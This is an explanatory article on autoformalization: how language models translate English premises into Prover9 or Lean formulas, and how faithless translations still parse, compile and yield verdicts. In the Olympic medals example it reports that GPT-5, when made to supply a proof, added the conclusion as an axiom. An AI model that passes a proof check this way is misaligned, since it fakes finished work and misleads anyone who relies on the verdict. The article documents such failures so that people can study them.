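# Formalization errors in theorem-proving pipelines: how mistranslated assumptions pass the checker and how they show

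## What the pipeline does and what the proof checker leaves unchecked

Formalization is the translation of text in a natural language, such as English, into formulas of a logic. The word also refers to the resulting formulas. When a language model does the translating, researchers call it autoformalization. One common purpose is to have a theorem prover do the reasoning. A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of one formula from a list of others. It applies the rules of logic exactly but cannot read English, so the language model, which reads English well but makes mistakes in long deductions, translates the text for it. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) describes a current pipeline with much the same stages. The model chooses a vocabulary and writes the formulas, a check confirms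 that the formulas use the vocabulary consistently, and then the prover runs.

The prover's guarantee covers only the formulas it receives. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound solver establishes what follows from an encoding, but not whether the encoding matches the original problem. If a formula misrepresents its sentence, the prover reasons correctly from a wrong assumption.

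### From three English sentences to a verdict

FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems that experts wrote in English, contains a puzzle about a reader named Harry. Trimmed and slightly reworded, it has three premises, which are the assumptions in the text, and a conclusion:

- A person who reads a book gains knowledge.
- A person who gains knowledge becomes smarter.
- Harry has read the book *Walden*.
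- Conclusion: Harry has become smarter.

The model first declares a vocabulary. First-order logic, the usual target language, has constants, which name objects, and predicates, which stand for properties of objects or relations between them. Each predicate has a fixed arity, the number of objects it applies to. Here `Harry` and `Walden` can serve as constants, `Person`, `Book`, `Gains` and `Smarter` as predicates of arity one, and `Reads` as a predicate of arity two, for the reader and the thing read. Olausson and colleagues print a translation in which GPT-4 instead treated knowledge as an object and wrote `Gains(x, Knowledge)`, which works equally well as long as every formula does the same. A prover only matches symbols, so it treats *like* and *likes*, an example from *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026), as two unrelated predicates.

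Next the model writes the axioms, which are the formal versions of the premises, and the goal, which is the formal version of the conclusion. In the input format of Prover9, a widely used prover for first-order logic, the result could look like this:

```
formulas(assumptions).
  all x all y (Person(x) & Book(y) & Reads(x,y) -> Gains(x)).
  all x (Person(x) & Gains(x) -> Smarter(x)).
  Person(Harry) & Book(Walden) & Reads(Harry,Walden).
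end_of_list.
```

formulas(goals).
  Smarter(Harry).
end_of_list.
```

The sign `&` means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The quantifier `all x` means that the formula after it holds for every object x, while `exists x` means that it holds for at least one. The top axiom therefore means that for any x and y, if x is a person, y is a book and x reads y, then x gains knowledge.

Even this short translation doesn't match the text exactly. The text states that *Walden* is a book but doesn't state that Harry is a person. Readers infer this from his name, and the puzzle's official answer, True, depends on it. The goal also omits a comparison, since "smarter" in English means smarter than Harry was before, while `Smarter(Harry)` doesn't refer to his earlier self. The omission is harmless here because the axiom about becoming smarter leaves out the same comparison.

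Prover9 dates from the 2000s, and its home page recommends a substantially revised version that Jeffrey Machado and Larry Lesyna released in March 2026. According to the manual for Prover9 (2009), the program works by refutation, which means it negates the goal, adds the negation to the assumptions and searches for a contradiction. For Harry, it adds `-Smarter(Harry)`, where the minus sign means "not". One axiom is that a person who gains knowledge becomes smarter, so Harry, who is a person, cannot have gained knowledge. But another axiom is that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read one. Prover9 finds this contradiction and reports that the theorem is proved.

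A pipeline must also check whether the opposite follows, so it can run the prover again with `-Smarter(Harry)` as the goal. This time the prover tries every available step without finding a contradiction. The pipeline returns True if the prover proved the goal, False if it proved the negation, and Uncertain if it proved neither. True and False are the definite verdicts. If both runs succeed, the axioms contradict each other. Canoğlu and Qara's algorithm would not detect this, because it tries the negation only after the goal has failed.

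Behind the verdicts stands the notion of entailment. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use the standard definition of a structure: a non-empty collection of objects, with one object assigned to each constant and, for each predicate, a list of the objects (or pairs of objects) of which it is true. A set of axioms A entails a goal g, written A ⊨ g, if g is true in every structure that makes all of A true. In these terms *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) defines the three answers:

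- True: A ⊨ g
- False: A ⊨ ¬g
- Uncertain (the paper's label is "Unknown"): neither holds

GPT-4's attempt at the puzzle shows how the result Uncertain can arise. It translated the premise about Harry only as `Reads(Harry, Walden)`, and Prover9 could prove neither the goal, `Smarter(Harry)`, nor its negation. A structure with two objects, Harry and Walden, shows why. In it, Harry reads Walden and no other predicate is true of anything. The shortened axiom holds, and so do the two general rules above, because they apply only to people and nothing in the structure is a person. The goal is false. If `Smarter` is made true of Harry and nothing else changes, the axioms still hold but the goal is true. The axioms therefore entail neither the goal nor its negation.

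A structure may leave Harry out of the class of persons because these problems use the open-world reading. Under this reading, as *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) explains, a claim is unknown unless the text states or implies that it is true or false. *ProofWriter* (2020), a benchmark of reasoning problems, has both an open-world version and a closed-world version, in which whatever nobody can prove counts as false. The choice matters for translation errors because GPT-4's shortened axiom would have produced False about Harry under a closed-world reading, instead of Uncertain.

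### Statements and proofs in Lean

Much recent work uses Lean in place of Prover9. Lean is an interactive prover, which means that a person or a model writes the proof, with help from automation, and the system checks it. A deliberately small program called the kernel does the checking and, according to the Lean reference manual, does nothing else. New work can also import definitions and theorems from Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics.

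Lean treats a statement and its proof separately, although people use the word "theorem" for both. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, defines `FermatsLastTheorem` as the statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The definition compiles, which means that Lean accepts it as well formed. But the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will compile a false statement like this one but not a proof of it.

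A writer can also put the keyword `sorry` where the proof belongs, and Lean will check the statement and leave the proof open. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) uses this in one experiment to separate the work into two stages. The model first writes axioms and a theorem that ends in `sorry`, then writes the proof with the axioms held fixed. Lean output that "compiles" may therefore contain a finished proof or only a well-formed statement. The compile rate, which is the share of outputs that Lean accepts as well formed, does not show what those outputs mean.

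Kim and colleagues use Lean on everyday puzzles like Harry's. The model declares the predicates, enters the translated premises as axioms, states the theorem and tries to prove it or its negation. When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. Those axioms include the translated premises, which the kernel takes as given.

### What each check covers

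Three properties need separate names. A formula has *syntactic validity* if it parses and type-checks, so that the prover accepts it as input. To test this, Clark and Katz check for syntax errors, unquantified variables and predicates whose arity changes. Olausson and colleagues give an example of the last fault, in which a model writes both `Summer(July4)` and `Loves(Alex, Summer)` and so uses `Summer` as both a predicate and an object. *Proof validity* means that each step of a derivation follows from the axioms and earlier steps. *Fidelity*, also called faithfulness or semantic correctness, means that the formula has the same meaning as the sentence it translates.

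An ambiguous sentence can have more than one faithful translation. In Clark and Katz's example, "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or other, or that there is one book they all read. Clark and Katz therefore count a translation as faithful if it is logically equivalent to at least one admissible reading of the sentence.

Kim and colleagues stress that proof validity and fidelity are independent, and small changes to Harry's axioms bear them out:

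| Change to the axioms | Accepted as input? | Verdict | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | True | Yes, if the reader grants that Harry is a person |
| A closing bracket is missing | No | None, only an error message | Does not arise |
| The axiom about Harry shrinks to `Reads(Harry,Walden)` | Yes | Uncertain | No |
| `Book(y)` drops out of the rule about reading | Yes | True | No |

Without `Book(y)`, the rule means that a person gains knowledge by reading anything. The formula is well formed, the proof is sound, and the answer is right, since Harry did read a book. But if he had read only a bus timetable, the same rule would still prove him smarter, which the English premises would not support. Olausson and colleagues ask for formulas that are "semantically valid", meaning that evaluating them gives the correct conclusion. This standard is looser than fidelity, and the rule without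 `Book(y)` meets it.

Singh and colleagues give a short proof that no method can detect the fault from the verdict alone. Any score that depends only on the verdict v is some function h(v). If two encodings of a problem yield the same verdict but only one is equivalent to a trusted reference, both receive the same score, so the score cannot rank the faithful one higher. The proof does not apply to methods that also use the problem or the formulas.

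### Two kinds of silence

Researchers often call these failures silent, and the word has two senses.

When a translation leaves out a condition, the solver reports no error, whereas a missing bracket produces an error that the model can read and fix. The Prover9 manual lists the codes with which a run can end: the program found a proof, hit a syntax error or a bug, ran out of things to try, exceeded a time or memory limit, and so on. None of these codes shows whether the formulas match the meaning of the original text. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, call the runs that end without an error the "silent region". The formulas in these runs may still be wrong, but systems that repair translations by feeding the solver's error messages back to the model have no message to use. *Sage* (2026), a system for translating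 mathematics into Lean, uses a similar term, "silent semantic failures", for the errors it was designed to prevent.

The verdict Uncertain comes without a reason. The text may leave the question open, the translation may have lost a fact that the proof needed, as GPT-4's did, or the search may have stopped too soon. NLTK, a Python toolkit whose formula notation Olausson and colleagues ask their models to use, connects to Prover9 through a short program, Garrette and Klein's *Interface to the Prover9 Theorem Prover*, which returns only yes or no for each goal. An exhausted search counts as "no", while a time or memory limit raises an exception that the pipeline's builder must decide how to handle. If the builder labels it Uncertain, the user cannot tell whether the text leaves the question open or the prover reached a limit. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding* draws a related distinction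 between "genuine" unknowns, where the premises don't settle the question, and "epistemic" ones, where they do but the system fails to commit to an answer.

### Everyday puzzles and mathematics

Translation errors occur in two settings. One is everyday-language problems like Harry's, where the model invents the vocabulary for each problem and writes every axiom from scratch. As Kim and colleagues note, no library constrains what counts as a valid translation, so an error can enter through any premise or the conclusion.

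In mathematics, the model states a theorem using terms that an existing library, usually Mathlib, already defines precisely. Mathlib also contains statements of some famous results, and the Lean community's guidelines page *Did you prove it?* notes that Mathlib's maintainers have checked those for Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. In honest work the model adds no axioms of its own, so the danger is that it mistranslates the statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. A faithful version requires a point x at which the function is at least as high as at every point y. Another plausible-looking version reverses the quantifiers and requires only that for every y there be some x at which the function is at least as high, which is trivially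 true because x can be y. Lean would accept a proof of either. A third version omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes it false for the empty set and therefore impossible to prove.

The settings overlap. When Mathlib lacks the definitions a theorem needs, someone has to write them. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib.

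Translation errors would be less serious if they usually led to a goal that cannot be proved and seldom to a confident wrong conclusion, as some claim. This is somewhat plausible, since a proof needs every one of its steps, and careless translation seems more likely to break a step, as GPT-4 did with *Walden*, than to create one. If the claim is right, everyday problems under the open-world reading should produce many needless Uncertain verdicts and few wrong definite ones. Mathematics should produce statements for which every proof attempt fails, and few false proofs, meaning correct derivations from a mistranslated text whose result does not hold of the original. The rule without `Book(y)` fits neither half of the claim, because it led to a proof and to the right answer, so a count of wrong verdicts would miss it.

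## Translating the text: the errors a parser accepts

Whether translation errors usually block a proof depends on which errors models make. A model first chooses names and then writes formulas with them. At either stage, it can depart from the text without breaking any rule of the formal language.

### Choosing the vocabulary

One fault is to give a single concept two names. Olausson and colleagues print an example by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The premises are "All squares have four sides" and "All four-sided things are shapes", and the conclusion is that all squares are shapes. GPT-3.5 wrote:

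```
all x (Square(x) -> FourSides(x)).
all x (FourSided(x) -> Shape(x)).
```

Prover9 returned Uncertain because nothing connects `FourSides` with `FourSided`. Using one name in both axioms repairs the translation. Each axiom is acceptable by itself, so a reader who checked them one at a time would pass both. *LOGICPO* (2025), which trains models to translate into first-order logic, lists inconsistent predicates among the reasons its models unexpectedly got Uncertain results.

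Different words with related meanings cause the same problem. *NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates one sentence at a time. It would translate the premise "John is the father of Alice" and the conclusion "John is the parent of Alice" using two unrelated predicates. A usable translation also needs the rule `all x all y (Father(x,y) -> Parent(x,y))`, which readers know but the text omits.

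A model can also give two concepts the same name. In another GPT-3.5 translation, the premise "Susan flies to LGA airport" and the conclusion "Susan flies from LGA airport" both became `Flies(Susan, LGA)`. A faithful translation would need two predicates, such as `FliesTo` and `FliesFrom`. The correct answer is False. Olausson and colleagues list the verdict as Uncertain, but the goal as printed is identical to an axiom, so a prover would return True.

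Then there are compounds. For the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a Nazi German politician, GPT-4 wrote the first of these formulas, and the second is a faithful alternative:

```
NaziGermanPolitician(HeinrichSchmidt).
Nazi(HeinrichSchmidt) & German(HeinrichSchmidt) & Politician(HeinrichSchmidt).
```

The conclusion was that Schmidt was German. A prover treats each name as a single symbol, so it cannot derive `German(HeinrichSchmidt)` from the first version. The compound would have done no harm in a problem that never mentioned his nationality separately, so a model has to consider the whole text when choosing predicates. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) reports similar compounds, such as `ProtectFromRain`. In its experiments, one model translated 55% of sentences correctly when it had to invent the predicates and 70% when it received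 an imperfect list of them, which suggests how much the choice of names matters.

A translation can also hide a negation inside a predicate name. One FOLIO puzzle about an animal called KiKi includes the premise "If an animal barks, then Jane does not like it". GPT-4 wrote `NotLike(Jane, x)` instead of the faithful `-Like(Jane, x)`. Olausson and colleagues attribute the resulting answer, Uncertain, to a missing fact, that KiKi is an animal. Adding that fact would not have been enough. The text implies that KiKi jumps and that Jane therefore likes KiKi, so KiKi cannot be an animal that barks. That last step needs a contradiction between liking and not liking, but Prover9 treats `Like` and `NotLike` as unrelated predicates.

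The names in these cases resemble the words of the text, but a model can also choose a predicate with a different meaning. Kim and colleagues describe a conclusion about "a design by Max". A faithful goal would use a predicate such as `DesignedBy`, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used `Adores`. It mentioned the substitution in its written reasoning, where it interpreted the phrase as designs that Max adores. It answered True, but the correct answer was False.

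### Writing the axioms

With the vocabulary settled, the model has to write a formula for each premise. Kim and colleagues sort the possible errors into four categories: mistranslation, fabrication, omission and contradiction. The types of mistranslation come from earlier studies of single sentences, one of which analysed 604,000 faulty translations by students. Kim and colleagues added the other categories because their problems have several premises, so a model can also skip one, invent one or make two of them conflict. Here is each type applied to a short sentence:

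| Category | Error | Sentence | Faithful | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Wrong connective | All dogs bark | `all x (Dog(x) -> Barks(x))` | `all x (Dog(x) & Barks(x))` |
| | Wrong negation | Jane is not tired | `-Tired(Jane)` | `Tired(Jane)` |
| | Wrong quantifier | Some dogs bark | `exists x (Dog(x) & Barks(x))` | `all x (Dog(x) -> Barks(x))` |
| | Wrong direction | All dogs bark | `all x (Dog(x) -> Barks(x))` | `all x (Barks(x) -> Dog(x))` |
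| | Wrong scope | If anyone sings, Jane leaves | `all x (Sings(x) -> Leaves(Jane))` | `(all x Sings(x)) -> Leaves(Jane)` |
| | Wrong predicate | Jane likes Max | `Likes(Jane,Max)` | `Loves(Jane,Max)` |
| | Wrong entity | Jane is tired | `Tired(Jane)` | `Tired(Max)` |
| | Wrong argument order | Harry read *Walden* | `Reads(Harry,Walden)` | `Reads(Walden,Harry)` |
| Fabrication | Fabricated axiom | (none) | (none) | `Rich(Harry)` |
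| | Conclusion as axiom | Conclusion: Harry is smarter | `Smarter(Harry)` as the goal only | `Smarter(Harry)` as an axiom too |
| Omission | Missing axiom | *Walden* is a book | `Book(Walden)` | (none) |
| | Dropped antecedent | All dogs bark | `all x (Dog(x) -> Barks(x))` | `all x Barks(x)` |
| Contradiction | Induced contradiction | Jane left | `Left(Jane)` | `Left(Jane)` and `-Left(Jane)` |

The wrong connective looks like a beginner's slip, but GPT-3.5 made it in the airport puzzle. The premise was "The departure and arrival can not be the same airport". The first formula below is faithful, and the second is the model's:

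```
all x all y (Departure(x) & Arrival(y) -> -SameAirport(x,y)).
all x all y (Departure(x) & Arrival(y) & -SameAirport(x,y)).
```

The model's formula means that everything, Susan included, is both a departure and an arrival, and that nothing is the same airport as itself. Olausson and colleagues suggest that the translation lacked the fact `SameAirport(LGA, LGA)`. Adding it to this axiom would have produced a contradiction, and a prover can prove anything from contradictory axioms.

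"Either … or" causes persistent trouble. The sign `|` stands for "or" in the inclusive sense, which is also true when both sides are. For "An animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel" the faithful formula has to exclude that case:

```
all x (Animal(x) -> ((Rabbit(x) & -Squirrel(x)) | (-Rabbit(x) & Squirrel(x)))).
```

GPT-4 used the inclusive "or" and dropped the condition, so its formula implies that everything is an animal. StarCoder+, a smaller open model, used the correct exclusive "or" but wrote `Rabbit(Animal)`, which treats "Animal" as the name of an individual. Olausson and colleagues consider FOLIO's official translation, `all x (Rabbit(x) | Squirrel(x))`, wrong. They also found no pattern in FOLIO's choice between the two readings, which is inclusive for "a person either studies or teaches" and exclusive for "a man is either kind or evil". A model's reasonable translation of such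 a sentence may therefore differ from the official one.

English often hides its negations inside words. Putra and colleagues found that *unable* and *unaware* confused their system, and the formula in one of their own illustrations has the error. The sentence offers two possibilities: Rina is a student and is unaware that caffeine is a drug, or she is no student and does know it. The first formula below is the faithful one, and the second is the one they print:

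```
(Student(Rina) & -Aware(Rina)) | (-Student(Rina) & Aware(Rina)).
(Student(Rina) & Aware(Rina)) | (-Student(Rina) & -Aware(Rina)).
```

Their system also sometimes puts "not" and "and" in the wrong order. "Alice is not a student and does not like coffee" requires `-Student(Alice) & -LikesCoffee(Alice)`. A formula that negates the whole conjunction, such as `-(Student(Alice) & LikesCoffee(Alice))`, only denies that both are true, so it would still hold if Alice liked coffee but was not a student. *LOGICPO* reports similar confusion over "neither … nor".

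The right quantifier for a word can depend on context, which a word-by-word translation misses. In the FOLIO premise "If someone studies, then they are a student", "someone" should be translated as `all`, since the rule covers anybody who studies. In "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts", it would ordinarily be read as `exists`. Kim and colleagues found that sentence translated with `exists` in one run and `all` in another.

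A dropped condition makes a rule apply too widely, as the rule without `Book(y)` did for Harry. GPT-3.5 produced a more drastic case from the premise "All vehicle registration plates in Istanbul begin with the number 34". The faithful version comes first:

```
all x (VehicleRegistrationPlate(x) & FromIstanbul(x) -> BeginsWith(x,34)).
all x (VehicleRegistrationPlate(x) -> BeginsWith(x,34)).
```

The second formula applies to every plate in the world. It caused no error in that puzzle because the model never declared any object to be a `VehicleRegistrationPlate`. The model had switched to the name `LicensePlate` for the plate that mattered.

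A translation can also omit part of the goal. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, 2026) examined five collections of Lean problems and found many such cases. In one 1983 olympiad problem, the solver must prove that a certain expression in the sides of a triangle is never negative and determine when it equals zero. Several circulating Lean versions contain only the inequality, so a complete proof of the Lean statement leaves the second part unanswered. A later version adds that the expression is zero exactly when the three sides are equal.

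### Facts that the text leaves unstated

Olausson and colleagues have a shorter classification than Kim and colleagues, with three types of failure:

- The formulas lack information that the text only implies, such as the fact that Harry is a person.
- The formulas lose information that the text does contain, because of how the model chose to represent it, as with `NaziGermanPolitician`.
- The formulas contain syntax errors.

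In an appendix, Olausson and colleagues add plain mistranslation as a fourth type, and they found very few instances of it from GPT-4. The classification fits the idea that translation mostly loses information and so mostly blocks proofs. But in two of the printed examples, the airport puzzle (filed under implied information) and the Istanbul puzzle (filed under lost information), the translation also contains an axiom that is much too strong.

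The two classifications conflict over implied facts. Olausson and colleagues count it as a failure when a model leaves out `Person(Harry)`, but Kim and colleagues instructed their automated judge to classify adding such a fact as a fabrication, of the subtype "world knowledge". Kim and colleagues concede that these additions are more ambiguous than an axiom that repeats the conclusion. FOLIO's official answers depend on some of these facts, so a translator that never adds any will miss answers that the benchmark counts as True.

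One of Kim and colleagues' cases shows how quickly a harmless addition becomes a doubtful one. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most in the last summer Olympic games. To get from the place to the event, a proof needs the extra rule that whoever won the most medals where an event took place won the most at that event. The text doesn't contain this rule, and the rule isn't true in general, since a city can host more than one event. OpenAI's GPT-5 kept place and event separate in its axioms, but when it had to supply a proof, it added the conclusion as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct answer, True, but it had translated both the premise about Tokyo and the conclusion as `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic`, which left nothing to prove.

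Mathematicians also leave assumptions unstated. In a 1991 competition problem, the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that at least 1991 points are red. Readers assume that the 997 points are distinct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the original Lean version in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, did not require this. If all the points coincide, there is only one red point, so the statement was false. It also paired each point with itself, which adds red points and makes the problem easier. The maintainers later corrected both faults.

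Contradictions need similar care, because the text itself may be inconsistent. Kim and colleagues found inconsistent stories in FOLIO. In one, a premise is that James works in the lab, and the next is that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. A faithful translation of that story has contradictory axioms.

### Sentences with more than one meaning

Clark and Katz's ambiguous sentence, "Every student read a book", takes a different formula for each of its readings:

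```
all y (Student(y) -> exists x (Book(x) & Read(y,x))).
exists x (Book(x) & all y (Student(y) -> Read(y,x))).
```

The second formula, which requires that all the students read the same book, entails the first, but the first does not entail the second. If Ann and Ben are the only students, and Ann read only *Walden* and Ben read only *Emma*, the first formula is true and the second is false. A model that writes the second formula therefore attributes a stronger claim to the text than a reader can be sure it makes, even though the formula is a legitimate translation. A pipeline that keeps only one formula per sentence chooses a reading without telling the user that the sentence is ambiguous.

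Ambiguous grammar multiplies a sentence's possible readings. In "Every student saw a teacher with a telescope", another of Clark and Katz's examples, the telescope may belong to the teacher or be the instrument the students used. Under either reading, there may have been one teacher or several. Clark and Katz cite human audits of translation datasets that found more than one legitimate reading in up to 48% of sentences. At that rate, ambiguity is routine, and a benchmark that accepts only one reference formula will mark some good translations as errors.

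Technical prose can also be mistranslated. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) translates programmers' comments into checks that a computer can run. One comment, on inserting an element into a list, states that a valid index will hold the new element afterwards. A list of three elements has positions 0, 1 and 2. Position 3 is not valid for reading an element, but it is valid for inserting one at the end. A formula that requires the index to be less than the length of the list therefore omits insertion at the end.

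### Library conventions in mathematics

Mathematical text is less ambiguous than everyday prose, and Mathlib supplies most of the vocabulary. But Lean and Mathlib have conventions of their own, and a formula that looks exactly like the textbook's can mean something else. Xena's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem went wrong because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0. Excluding 0 repairs it:

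```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Zero can also have the opposite effect, making a theorem trivial to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an early CombiBench problem about an infinite sequence of letters that repeats with minimal period N. The Lean version expressed "minimal" by requiring that no natural number smaller than N be a period. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and shifting any sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 always counts as a period. No sequence could meet the requirement, so any claim about such sequences could be proved.

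Subtraction is another trap. The difference of two natural numbers in Lean has to be a natural number, so when the true result would be negative Lean returns 0, and 3 − 5 = 0. Programmers call this truncated subtraction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found it at work in FormalMATH, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems. Problem 5164 concerns two sets of numbers:

- M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, which gives 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on.
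- N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b.

Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N is 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and the correct answer is that M is contained in N. The Lean version does the arithmetic in natural numbers. For b = 1 it computes 1 − 4 as 0 and adds 5 to get 5, and b = 2, 3 and 4 also give 5. From b = 5 onwards the results agree with ordinary arithmetic, so Lean's N is 5, 10, 17 and so on. The statement is false because 2 is in M but not in Lean's N, which is instead contained in M.

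Division by zero works on the same principle. On paper a/0 has no value, but in Mathlib it equals 0. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) explains the reason for such "junk values". Earlier versions of Lean required a proof that the denominator was not zero wherever a formula contained a division, and those proofs made formulas awkward to rewrite. With the convention, users need the condition only in theorems that depend on it. However, copying a statement from a textbook can now introduce an error. "For every real number x, x/x = 1" is a harmless shorthand on paper, but it is false in Lean because 0/0 = 0. Lean will also accept a proof that "some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0", which is false on paper, by taking x = 0.

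Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched 13 versions of their five collections for risky patterns. Division without a guard against zero was the most common, with 1,518 warnings. Because the versions overlap, the same problem can be counted more than once. Only 398 of the 4,833 warnings of all kinds came with a machine-checked proof that something was wrong.

A related junk value spoiled the Lean version of a 2017 Putnam problem. In the problem, f(x) is an infinite sum of powers of x, each with coefficient 0 or 1. Given that f(2/3) = 3/2, the task is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational. According to *Maestro* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for writing Lean proofs, the Lean version has `f 1/2` where it needs `f (1/2)`. Lean applies a function before it divides, so `f 1/2` means f(1) divided by 2. At x = 1 the sum grows without limit, and Lean assigns such a sum the value 0. The statement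 therefore requires 0/2 to be irrational. The system disproved it and 21 other benchmark statements, most of which also contained translation errors.

*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classifies such faults as implementation errors, one of three groups in its taxonomy of 28 types of error for mathematics in Lean. The other two groups are semantic errors, which concern the mathematical content, such as a wrong quantifier or a misunderstood concept, and constraint errors, which concern the conditions under which a statement should hold. Implementation errors arise when a formula looks right on paper but Lean computes something different, as with truncated subtraction or misplaced precedence like that in `f 1/2`. A mathematician who doesn't know Lean's conventions could miss these errors even when comparing the formula with the textbook.

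### What a parser or type checker catches

Formal languages rule out some errors. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) lists the main ones for first-order logic: unmatched brackets, unfinished formulas, variables without a quantifier, predicates that change their number of arguments, and names used for both an object and a predicate. Such errors were common in early systems. Olausson and colleagues found them in 38% of the translations by StarCoder+, 24% of those by GPT-3.5 and 13% of those by GPT-4. The most frequent error was using one symbol with several arities. For example, when `Summer` appeared with arities 1 and 0, Prover9 stopped and reported the symbol and both arities.

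This check catches inconsistent use of a name, but not the use of different names for the same concept. Prover9 reports an error if one formula about Harry has `Gains(x)` and another has `Gains(x, Knowledge)`. It accepts `Gains(x)` in one and `GainsKnowledge(x)` in the other, although the mistake is much the same.

Tools also differ in what they reject. StarCoder+ once translated "A man is either kind or evil" as `Kind(x) | Evil(x)`, with no quantifier. Clark and Katz's well-formedness check would reject this formula, but Prover9 accepts it. By default, Prover9 treats an unquantified `x` as universally quantified, so the formula means that everything is kind or evil.

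Lean's type checker can catch more errors if the translation declares distinct types. If a model declares persons and books as separate types and `Reads` as a relation between a person and a book, Lean will reject `Reads Walden Harry`. But in the worked examples that Kim and colleagues gave their models, every object has the same type, `obj`, so Lean accepts a statement that a book reads a person. Lean also normally requires a file to declare each name before using it, which should expose misspellings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that Lean's `autoImplicit` feature can defeat this safeguard. When a model mistypes a variable or omits a type declaration, Lean may silently add the unknown name as a new parameter, and the file compiles.

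Better syntax doesn't guarantee better translations. Putra and colleagues' system has a model fill in a tree of logical parts, which an ordinary program then converts into formulas. They compared it with a method that blocks output that violates the formal language's grammar. Their system improved both syntax and final answers on FOLIO for most of the 13 models they tried. But with the largest, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the share of syntactically correct sentences rose from 81% to 99% while the share of correct answers fell from 61% to 40%.

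Repairing rejected formulas can make them parse without correcting their meaning. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) found that Prover9 rejected 341 of 2,040 translations from Olausson and colleagues' system, mostly for inconsistent arities or malformed formulas. It also cites earlier work in which a repair step increased the share of translations that ran but lowered accuracy, because more of the formulas had the wrong meaning.

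## Working out what a translation error will do to the verdict

A formula with the wrong meaning can block a proof or permit a false one. The effect depends mainly on whether the formula is stronger or weaker than the faithful translation. One formula is stronger than another if it entails the other but not vice versa. For example, `Person(Harry) & Reads(Harry,Walden)` is stronger than `Reads(Harry,Walden)`.

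### Axioms that are too weak or too strong

If the model's axioms A are weaker than the faithful axioms P, then P ⊨ A, so anything that A entails also follows from P. Every definite verdict is then correct, and the only harm is that some proofs are lost, as happened when GPT-4 left out that Harry is a person. An empty list of axioms, the weakest possible translation, never produces a wrong definite verdict but proves almost nothing.

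If A is stronger than P, then A ⊨ P. Everything that followed from the text still follows, but other statements may now follow too, possibly including the goal.

Some researchers change the strength of axioms on purpose. In *Information loss in knowledge compilation*, Schachte, Søndergaard and colleagues (2010) study a technique that replaces a body of formulas with a simpler approximation to answer questions faster. If the approximation is weaker, a "yes" also holds for the original, but a "no" is "of no help". If it is stronger, only a "no" carries over. In *A theory of abstraction*, Giunchiglia and Walsh (1992) give a general theory of such simplifications, classing them as theorem-decreasing (deleting axioms, for instance) or theorem-increasing (adding them). One of their examples is ABSTRIPS, an early planning program that ignored minor conditions in its first draft of a plan. It might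 plan to climb an object without checking that the object was climbable. Dropping `Book(y)` from the rule about reading is the same kind of change, except that ABSTRIPS dealt with the missing conditions later, while a formalization pipeline does not detect that any are missing.

Whether an error strengthens or weakens a formula depends on where in the formula it falls. In *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, ten Cate and Comer (2025) call an occurrence of a predicate positive if it lies inside an even number of negations, and negative if the number is odd. Since `p -> q` is shorthand for `-p | q`, the condition of a rule is in a negative position. Replacing a predicate with a broader one weakens the formula in a positive position and strengthens it in a negative one. Deleting a predicate from a conjunction has the same effect as replacing it with one that is true of everything. Losing `Person(Harry)`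 from a fact therefore weakens the axioms, while losing `Book(y)` from a rule's condition strengthens them. Kim and colleagues class both a missing axiom and a dropped condition as omissions, so their category includes some errors that weaken the axioms and others that strengthen them.

Some translation errors can block a valid conclusion or allow an invalid one, depending on the other premises. Suppose a model translates "All dogs bark" as `all x (Barks(x) -> Dog(x))`. If the other premise is that Rex is a dog, the prover can no longer derive that he barks. If the other premise is that Rex barks, the prover will wrongly derive that he is a dog.

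### The goal and its negation

The effects are reversed for the goal. A goal that is too strong requires the prover to establish more than the conclusion, so the prover can fail even when the conclusion follows. A goal that is too weak lets the prover succeed without establishing the conclusion.

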